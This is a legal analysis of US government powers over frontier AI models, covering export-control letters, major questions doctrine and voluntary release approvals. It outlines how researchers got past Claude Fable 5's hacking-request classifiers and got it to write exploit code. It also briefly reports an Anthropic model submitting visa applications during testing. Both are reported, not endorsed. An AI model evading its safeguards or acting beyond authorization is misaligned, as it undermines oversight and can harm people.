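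During the argument of the companion case, Kagan asked the lawyers to consider a future statute on AI. She said Congress would know that it was leaving gaps, because it "can hardly see a week in the future" on AI, as Roll Call reported, and might well prefer an agency to fill them. She thought the Court was no better placed and said it did not "even know what the questions are about AI, let alone the answers", as the newsletter The Brainyacts reported.

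Congress can deal with much of this by saying in the statute that the agency is to fill the gaps. In the *Loper Bright* argument, Justice Sotomayor said that a word like "reasonable" gives the agency a choice within limits. Paul Clement, who represented the fishing companies, agreed that some terms leave an agency room to decide, and the Court accepted this in its opinion. When the best reading of a statute gives an agency discretion, judges check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly.

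Clement gave broadband internet as an example of a question that does belong to judges. A 1996 law sets different rules for an "information service" and a "telecommunications service". He said that broadband must be one or the other and that an agency should not be able to change the answer from one day to the next. Sotomayor objected that the technology keeps changing, so a definition that fits today may not fit new facts.

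An AI statute would produce questions of both kinds. If it required "appropriate" tests of hacking ability before a model's release, the agency could choose the tests and replace them when they became too easy. But if the statute did not define "release", a judge would have to decide whether the word covers giving the model to 150 partner organizations, and would consider the agency's opinion without being bound by it. A careful drafter would define the word or expressly let the agency define it.

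### How big is "major", and who gains?

Critics complain that nobody can say in advance how large a question has to be, and the tariff case supports them. Gorsuch and Kavanaugh used the same four clues to decide whether Congress had clearly authorized the tariffs. Kavanaugh thought all four favored the president. Gorsuch thought three went against him, and agreed only that tariffs are within a president's expertise. If two judges who both believe in the doctrine can differ that much, an agency's lawyers will find it hard to predict how a court will rule.

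Gorsuch's history suggests a possible reply. In 1765 an English judge, Lord Camden, ruled against a government minister who had ordered the seizure of an author's papers, and said that such a power should be "as clear as it is extensive". On this view, the required clarity grows with the size of the power, so there is no threshold to find. Judges use sliding scales elsewhere, so the reply is defensible, but it gives little help to an agency trying to work out whether its statute is clear enough.

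The other complaint is that the doctrine moves power to judges. In her dissent in the coal case, Kagan wrote that the Court had made itself "the decision-maker on climate policy", in place of Congress or the expert agency. Brookings' *As technology races forward* applies her warning to AI and finds it even more frightening that the Court could become the expert on that subject. In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Kagan herself asked what rules would constrain the development of AI and predicted that courts would play "a commanding role" in every area of regulation, as The New Republic reported.

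Justice Thomas, one of the Court's conservatives, said in April 2026 that the Court would face challenges with AI and added, "I don't even know what that is," according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Needs Congress to Help on AI, Clarence Thomas Says* (2026). He thought Congress should have dealt with some of these matters already.

Gorsuch answers that the doctrine is "pro-Congress". A court that rules against an agency sends the question back to the legislature rather than setting climate or AI policy itself. He also points out that if judges wrongly find that an old law gives the president a power, Congress can hardly ever take it back, because the president will veto the attempt. If they wrongly deny him the power, Congress can correct the mistake more easily, because he will gladly sign a law that grants it.

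This is the best argument for the doctrine, but it assumes that Congress will act. After a court rules against an agency, the question in theory goes to Congress, but until Congress acts, the decision stays with whoever had it before, which for frontier models is usually the lab. The doctrine protects Congress against the executive, but "pro-Congress" does not quite describe it, because it also protects the labs against both. Someone who trusts the labs more than the president will not mind this side effect.

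### A licensing rule under an old law

Suppose an imaginary Safe Computing Act of 1985 lets the Commerce Department "regulate the sale of computer products to protect the public". For forty years the department has used the act to require electrical safety labels. In 2027 it announces that nobody may sell access to a frontier model without a license, which it will refuse whenever it considers the model too dangerous.

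Nearly every factor suggests that the rule would raise a major question. It would control the main product of companies that investors value at hundreds of billions of dollars or more. It would also settle an ongoing political dispute, since Congress has been discussing a framework for frontier models and Trump's order of June 2026 disclaimed any mandatory license. The agency would be claiming a new power under a law older than the technology, and the law's terms, "regulate" and "protect the public," could cover almost anything.

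Whether the department has the relevant expertise is the hardest question. The government could argue that it knows this subject better than anyone else in Washington because its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models before release. But testing models for companies that volunteer is quite different from deciding which products to allow.

The rule would probably lose, but the justices would split differently than in the tariff case. The argument that six justices accepted there would not help the labs, because licensing is an ordinary way to regulate. IEEPA itself lets the president act through "licenses". Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson might well uphold the rule, given their past dissents. The labs would need the major questions doctrine, which has more support in domestic matters than the three votes it got in the tariff case. Kavanaugh calls himself a strong proponent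 of the doctrine, and he objected to its use in foreign affairs. He, Thomas and Alito joined Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett in the majority in the coal case.

The government would therefore have good reason to present its rule as foreign policy. It might say the license exists to keep dangerous models away from hostile armies. If that persuaded the three tariff dissenters, the labs would have only three likely votes for applying the doctrine. A judge should scrutinize that claim when the rule also covers sales between American companies.

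In one of Gorsuch's old cases, the town of Cahaba, Alabama, whose charter expressly allowed it to license liquor sales, set the price of a license at $1,000. In 1857 a court freed a man whom the town had jailed for failing to pay a fine for selling liquor without a license. The judges reasoned that the fee was high enough to amount to a ban, and that a power to license did not include a power to prohibit. A lab could make the same argument against a licensing scheme whose requirements nobody could meet.

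A more modest rule would be more likely to be upheld. Requiring sellers of frontier models to report serious security failures would cost little and would not differ much from requiring safety labels. The Court's decision on health care workers suggests that an agency may do something new under an old law when the new action resembles what the agency already does.

### Saying who decides

Congress could save the licensing rule from a major questions challenge by enacting one sentence: "The Secretary of Commerce may require a license for the release of a frontier model." The doctrine would require Congress only to say clearly who may decide, not to decide for itself which models are too dangerous, how to test them or how much risk the country should accept.

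Congress doesn't have to use any particular wording either. Gorsuch said that "tariff", "duty" or "tax on imported goods" would have been enough in IEEPA. In an AI statute, a clear reference to advanced computer models and to a power to forbid their release should be enough.

That sentence might still violate the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to supply an intelligible principle to guide the secretary's choice. The imaginary Unacceptable Risk Act has this problem, although it easily passes the major questions test because it names frontier models. The Safe Computing Act has the opposite problem, at least when the department stretches it to cover AI. A court could find that the act gives enough guidance for labels on computers and still refuse to read it as authorizing a licensing system.

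Kavanaugh drew the same distinction in the tariff case. The companies had also argued that IEEPA would be an invalid delegation if it did allow the tariffs. He noted that this argument, which no justice relied on, would have defeated the tariffs even if Congress had written the word "tariff" into the act.

Congress can respond to a ruling like the one the FDA lost in 2000 by expressly granting the power the agency lacked. In 2009 it passed a law giving the FDA power over tobacco products. The law let the agency set standards for cigarettes and restrict how companies sold them, and it left most of the detailed choices to the agency's scientists. But Congress kept one decision for itself by forbidding the agency to ban cigarettes altogether.

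## Do existing laws let the US government block or recall a model?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to issue an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Until then, export-control law had affected AI almost entirely through restrictions on chips. The department cancelled the order after 18 days, before any court had ruled on it.

### From release to withdrawal

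On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous hacking requests. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to bypass the safeguards, and their report reached the government.

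At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, the company needed a license to give any foreign national, including people living in the United States and its own employees, access to either model. That evening, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

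On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", Fortune reported. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

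Both sides accept that someone got past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the technique, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the flaw or pull the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

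Anthropic said the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same ones. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

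If Anthropic's tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody from the attack described in the report. Officials were presumably worried that a better version of the technique could have unlocked the underlying model's much greater hacking ability, and the tests do not rule that out. But the letter gave no technical details, and Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who tested the old and new safeguards, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

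### What an is-informed letter does

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to send sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the system through the Export Administration Regulations. The bureau usually publishes a list of controlled items and leaves exporters to work out whether they need a license.

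The bureau can use an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a license for something it could freely export before. It does not have to propose a rule or invite comments first. The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. No earlier letter had covered every foreign person in the world.

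Lutnick's letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, gave two legal grounds.

### Emerging technology

One was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act. It requires the department to control emerging technologies essential to national security, and it mentions "informing a person that a license is required for export" as one way to do so. Congress therefore explicitly approved this kind of letter.

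However, the section covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires the president to run a regular process in which several departments identify emerging technologies, with a period for public notice and comment. The regulations normally let the bureau skip public comment, but the act requires it here.

Four House members, two from each party, raised the problem in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had completed this process for the two models and, if not, why it thought it could bypass the process. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads the bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. For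 is-informed letters, he said, "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a license (S&P Global, 2026).

That doesn't answer the House members' question. It fairly describes licensing, where the State, Defense and Energy departments review each application, but Section 4817 requires other departments to take part earlier, when the government decides whether a technology is emerging and essential. If the government never identified these models, or some category that includes them, Lutnick had nothing to enforce under this section.

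Section 4817 also forbids the department to control "informational materials", a category Congress created to protect books, films and similar works from sanctions. An Anthropic customer argued in court that Fable 5 and its answers belong in that category. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats this as a limit on sanctions law that the export regulations lack. But section 4817 incorporates the limit by cross-reference, so it would apply to this part of Lutnick's case. The customer's argument is still far from certain to succeed. A program that writes working code on request is not much like a film, and a judge might reasonably reject the argument for that reason.

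### Military intelligence

Lutnick's other ground was a regulation about foreign military intelligence services. The 2018 act requires the president to control Americans' dealings with those services, and the bureau cited that requirement when it issued its *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021).

The current text of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau send a company an is-informed letter when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The rule names agencies in ten of those countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

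The risk is plausible, since any military intelligence service would want a model with Mythos 5's hacking ability. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the public record gives the finding a factual basis. It is much harder to see how a rule about ten countries' intelligence services supports a ban that also covers civilians, such as a dentist in Portugal or a Canadian engineer at Anthropic. Mayer Brown calls the worldwide requirement "without precedent".

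The government's best answer is that spies sign up under false identities. A ban on accounts in Moscow achieves little if a Russian officer can open one from Lisbon, and the regulation does refer to "diversion" and to military intelligence users "wherever located". But an officer who can pose as a Portuguese customer can also pose as an American one, and the letter did not restrict Americans.

The bureau reviews license applications under this section of the regulation with a "presumption of denial". Lutnick formally told Anthropic to apply for permission, but under the ordinary policy the company should have expected a refusal, and it got its models back by negotiating.

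### Does using a model export it?

Both grounds let the department control exports and certain transfers, so the order also depended on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner asks Fable 5 a question.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include sending an item out of the country and releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a deemed export because the law treats the release as an export to the recipient's home country. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, do not count as foreign for this purpose.

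Fable 5 is a closed-weight model, so its users receive only answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes between the things the government might have been trying to control, and the law fits some of them much better than others.

| What the order would control | Fit with export law | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good, since the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees who handle them |
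| Dangerous answers | Arguable, since an answer may contain controlled technology | Foreign users who seek such answers |
| Any use of the model | Poor, since users never receive the weights | Every foreign user |

Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.15*, technology or source code is released only if someone inspects an item in a way that "reveals" it, or if people exchange it in speech or writing. When the bureau revised its rules in 2016, it explained that potential access alone is not a release. It had told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without giving them the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that the industry has relied on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

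The government could reply that access to a model may eventually yield something close to a copy of it. In distillation, someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this.

The Harvard essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translation of it called object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the regulation expressly excludes object code from its definition of a deemed export. If laborious extraction does not count for software, it is hard to see why it should count for a model. Distillation also takes a huge number of questions, so it would justify a limit on bulk use much more easily than a ban on every foreign user.

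Rozenshtein suggests another argument. The regulations define technology as information "necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 wrote instructions for building such software, the answer might itself be technology, and sending it to a user in Brazil would plainly be an export. This seems right, but it applies to hardly any of Fable's answers. The department would therefore have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop those few, which again depends on the disputed facts about Amazon's report.

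Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible", while the Harvard essay called it "novel and uncertain" and called treating a model's reply as a release "a considerable stretch". Their views are closer than these quotations suggest, because Rozenshtein also considered it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. He wrote before the letter was public and was partly comparing it with the Defense Department's attempt to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which he thought legally dubious. The Harvard essay has the better argument given the text of Lutnick's letter, which restricted the models as a whole and did not mention any category of dangerous answers.

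An order limited to the weights would have had a much stronger legal basis, and almost no customer would have noticed it. It would have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some the company might have needed to fix the flaw.

### Americans and open weights

Export law also does not let the Commerce Department stop an American company from serving Americans, however "release" is read. Fable 5 became unavailable in the United States only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from the others. A lab that checked every user's identity at sign-up could have complied with the same letter and kept serving Americans.

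The law also does little about open-weight models. The regulations generally exempt "published" software, meaning software available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used this exemption for Fable 5. That looks doubtful, since its customers never received a copy they could pass on. But the exemption does fit well when a lab posts its weights online, so the department has the least power over open-weight releases, which nobody can reverse.

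### The bill to cover remote access

In January 2026 the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote use of controlled items as well as exports. The bureau did not then treat cloud computing services as exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The sponsors mainly wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. But the U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to any item under the act's jurisdiction, which could include a model.

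The bill had not become law when the department issued its letter. On June 25, the advocacy group FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), and at the end of June the bill was with the Senate Banking Committee. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

The House had just voted to give the department this power, but courts give little weight to such a vote as evidence that the department lacked it. When a Chinese company made a similar argument about another export bill, Judge Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, answered for a federal appeals court that an amendment may simply settle a dispute over what the law already means. The same applies to the statement by the bill's Senate sponsors, when they introduced their version, that the 2018 act "does not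 explicitly address remote access" (Office of Sen. McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The bureau's own advisory opinions are better evidence that the department lacked the power.

If passed, the bill would settle only whether the controls cover remote access. The department would still have to show that a model is a controlled item. Mayer Brown suggests it could do this openly by adding models above certain technical thresholds to the published control list. This would at least treat all labs alike, whereas in June the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities.

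### Was this a major question?

Several of the signs that trigger the major questions doctrine are present. By Anthropic's account, Lutnick recalled a product that had reached hundreds of millions of people. The department had never used export law to control access to an AI model, and its own opinions suggested that it could not. Congress was considering a bill on the same subject. The statutory language is general and the regulations are old. Their definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, when it did not refer to chatbots.

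There is a strong case on the other side. The statute here is about forbidding things, whereas in the tariff dispute the government had to find a power to tax in the word "regulate". The act lets the secretary list controlled items and restrict their export, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarized it in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). Novelty also counts for less than usual here, because Congress wrote the section on emerging technology for things it could not yet name. Controlling sensitive technology is the bureau's daily work. The order also concerned national security. By Justice Kavanaugh's count, six justices would not apply the doctrine at all in that area, at least if the case also counts as foreign affairs.

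The major questions doctrine would probably not decide a case about this letter. The letter's main weakness is that "export" and "release" do not ordinarily describe answering a stranger's question, and even a judge who rejects the doctrine could agree. The doctrine would matter more if the department turned its letter into a standing rule that every lab needs a license before it lets foreigners use a frontier model. Few labs could afford to lose all their foreign users, so such a rule would work much like a general licensing system, and Congress gave no sign in 2018 that it was creating one.

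### Other statutes

Officials and scholars have looked for other laws that might let the government block or recall a model. Before the events of 2026, the Institute for Law & AI surveyed about a dozen and concluded that they could not support a full system of oversight, though some could support parts of one.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president steer private industry for national defense. In October 2023, President Biden used its information-gathering power in an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, security and safety test results. The Commerce Department was requiring such reports by January 2024. Critics objected that the act was about producing things, not restricting them. The institute's survey describes that objection as weak but acknowledges that the government had mostly used the power for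 one-off surveys of defense suppliers, whereas Biden wanted reports indefinitely. Nobody had tested the order in court by the time of the survey, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

A duty to report would not have blocked a release. Another part of the act lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities". In theory, he could give scarce chips only to labs that met safety conditions, which would amount to a license to train. The institute called this use unprecedentedly aggressive, and no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War. It also would not affect models that labs had already trained. Congress renews the act for limited periods, and the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025, so any new plan would depend on a later extension.

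The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law at issue in the tariff case, has some advantages over export law. It covers transactions as well as exports, and the Treasury already uses it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia. In a declared emergency, the president could probably use it to cut named adversaries off from a model, but a ban on all foreigners would be much harder to justify. The act also contains the original exemption for informational materials, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard essay calls this basis "even shakier" than export law.

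Some powers apply to a lab's business rather than its model. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive claims, so it could act against a lab that lied about its safeguards. The government can also attach conditions to federal money. The Defense Department tried to go further when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the department's actions in an order reproduced on LessWrong as *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Even a valid designation would not take a product away from the public, because it would govern only who may supply the military.

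### Who can check the Commerce Department?

A company that thinks an agency has misread its statute can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the court will decide what the statute means. But section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from the act's rules on public comment and judicial review.

A company can still bring an ultra vires claim, arguing that the agency acted entirely outside its powers. Katsas explained that these claims are hard to win because the company must show that the agency broke a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. His court has compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass.

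The Commerce Department put the owner of a spinning mill in Xinjiang on an export blacklist over forced labor. In court, the owner pointed out that the section of the act that creates the blacklist refers to threats such as weapons and terrorism and does not mention human rights. The court replied that another clause lets the department take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the act unless some law forbids it. It added that judges owe the executive extra deference on national security and foreign policy.

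By that standard, a lab would need a specific prohibition to defeat the June letter, not just a better reading of "release". Section 4817 may contain two, since it covers only technologies the government has identified and says the secretary "may not control" informational materials. Neither would defeat the military intelligence ground, and the department could add the catch-all clause that kept it from losing the Xinjiang case. The lab's best reply would be that the power to carry out an export law applies only when there is an export.

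The major questions doctrine is hard to apply to an ultra vires claim, because an unclear statute counts against the agency under the doctrine but in the agency's favor in an ultra vires claim. A court would have to choose between the two approaches, and its choice could easily decide the result.

No court ruled on these questions in 2026. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, before any ruling on whether the order was lawful. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer complained that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and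 without process", in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

The same thing could happen again. A lab under such an order loses money every day and can usually get its model back sooner by making concessions than by waiting for a judgment. Once the lab has its model back, a judge has little left to decide.

Congress has so far responded to the order with questions. In their letter, the House members asked twelve, including whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. At the July hearing, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks, and that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation was responsible for assessing models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior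 Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler told another critic that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, because the president's June executive order made cooperation voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the order. That warning can work even if a court would strike down a second letter, because the lab would have to keep its model from foreign customers until then.

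## Does a voluntary approval system need a vote of Congress?

Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited a statute when he acted against Anthropic. In most of its other dealings with the labs over frontier models in 2026, the Trump administration only made requests, and the labs agreed to them.

A president can ask a private company to do something without a statute, but to order it he needs either a statute or a power of his own under the Constitution. President Truman had neither when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in 1952. Whether the approvals of 2026 needed a vote of Congress therefore depends mostly on whether the labs could have refused.

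### From an executive order to a green light

Trump's order of June 2 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for the labs. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order allows up to 30 days for review. The draft allowed longer, which the industry reportedly worried would delay its products. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks reportedly opposed the draft, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order (The Washington Times, 2026).

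The order's licensing clause only prevents officials from treating the section on frontier models as authority for a mandatory license, although The Washington Times described it as a prohibition. Under another clause, agencies keep whatever powers they have from other laws, and Lutnick used one of those powers ten days later. The text on the White House website also includes a standard disclaimer that the order creates no right anyone can enforce against the government, so a lab that officials forced to wait could not sue under the licensing clause.

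The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked the company to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The preview opened on June 26 to around 20 companies. Altman publicly called the limited release "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release, as the Center for American Progress noted.

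The June order covers early access and the choice of first partners, but it has no step at which anyone approves a public launch. According to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026), the White House had also said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. That statement is hard to reconcile with approving customers one at a time.

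The framework that officials finished in early August may contain an approval step, but the administration did not publish the framework. Twenty-eight groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump on September 9 to release it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret. But they argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies puts smaller labs at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see the framework if it is going to write safeguards into law.

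### The accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, does something different. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Musk's company SpaceX. They agreed that a lab should have four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described them:

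- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure problems get fixed

The auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord gives officials no say over a release. Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

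On December 3 the companies agreed to the deadlines for hiring auditors and adopting minimum standards. They also promised to form the internal team and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. They said only that they "will aim" to convene the board committees by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A company can hire an auditor without a vote of Congress. Limits on giving governmental power to private auditors would matter only if a law made their verdicts binding. A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated a company's broken privacy promises as deception, and it could try the same theory against a lab that told customers about an audit that never happened. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House task force that negotiated the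 dates, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

The task force has sometimes spoken as if the voluntary agreement were mandatory. In October it told labs to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their models. It was responding to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

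### Why the delegation doctrines don't help

Congress granted no power here, so the nondelegation doctrine does not apply. The major questions doctrine applies only when an agency claims power under a statute, but OpenAI mentioned only the June order in connection with the request, and that order cites no statute on AI.

Ordinary administrative law has a similar gap. Courts generally review only final agency actions that have legal consequences, and a request that a company may lawfully refuse has none.

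Somebody also has to sue. OpenAI complained in public, but it launched broadly within two weeks and will presumably want the same officials' goodwill next time. Customers outside the first 20 had to wait, but OpenAI did not owe them access to a new model.

An official who stretches an old statute to hold up a release may have to defend that reading before a judge, while one who gets the same delay with a phone call usually won't have to go to court. This gives officials an awkward incentive to make the phone call instead, and the incentive grows as courts become stricter about statutes.

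### When a request becomes a threat

The main legal limit on such phone calls comes from the First Amendment, and the leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission had no power to ban a book, but it sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered objectionable. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done in response. One distributor pulled the titles and sent back unsold copies.

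The state argued that the commission was only giving advice. The Supreme Court accepted that the distributor could have ignored the notices without breaking the law, but still ruled against the commission because people do not lightly disregard "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same rule to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, met executives from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to the NRA, she told them she would be less interested in pursuing Lloyd's for unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that this conduct, if it happened as alleged, violated the First Amendment, even though some of the insurance violations were real. An official may criticize a group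 and urge others to shun it, but may not threaten to use government power against them in order to suppress the group's speech.

To tell persuasion from coercion, courts look at the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, how the listener understood the request, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing. Nobody has published the GPT-5.6 request, so its tone is unknown. The two White House offices had no licensing power of their own. But the Commerce Department had already acted against Fable 5, which was still offline on the day OpenAI opened its preview. By Sacks's account, the department sent its letter after Anthropic had refused an informal request to fix or withdraw the model. OpenAI had little need to be told the possible consequences of refusing.

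A court could well find that coercive, but a First Amendment claim also requires speech. Some courts have treated source code as speech, but in 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to say the same of a chatbot's output. As far as anyone knows, officials were worried about hacking, not about opinions GPT-5.6 might express. The claim would be much stronger if officials demanded political changes to a model's answers as a condition of approval. The Center for American Progress fears such demands and says secrecy would make them easy to hide.

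The law gives less protection against government pressure when speech is not involved. In *Wilkie v. Robbins* (2007), a Wyoming rancher said that federal land officials had harassed him for years to make him grant a right of way across his ranch. The Supreme Court refused to let him sue them for damages over the campaign as a whole, so he had to contest their actions one by one.

Someone other than the company that gives in can sue. Book publishers brought the Rhode Island case, and the NRA brought the New York one. A developer whose business depended on GPT-5.6 might bring a similar suit. In another 2024 case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, social media users failed because they could not show that official pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts. That link would be unusually easy to prove here, since OpenAI announced it. Getting a remedy would be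 harder, because the Supreme Court does not allow damages suits against federal officials for retaliating against speech, and an injunction is of little use against a delay that ends after two weeks.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress thinks the administration has built the "functional equivalent" of a licensing system, because officials decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The center imagines the White House naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. It also suggests that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's.

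The libertarian Cato Institute reaches much the same conclusion. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that it is worse than an open one. He dislikes the FDA's drug approval process, but a formal system like it must give reasons, hear appeals and stay within limits that Congress set. Nobody outside the talks knows why GPT-5.6 was considered too risky in June but safe enough in July.

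Favoritism is hard to rule out under those conditions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a Trump-aligned political committee, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). There is no evidence that the donation affected the treatment of GPT-5.6, but published criteria would allow anyone to check.

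Londoño goes too far when he says that companies that skip the tests will likely face retaliation. His example is Anthropic, which says it tested Fable 5 with government officials before releasing it. If Sacks is right, Anthropic's offense was refusing a later request. That still supports the broader claim that refusing is risky, but one case is weak evidence that a system exists.

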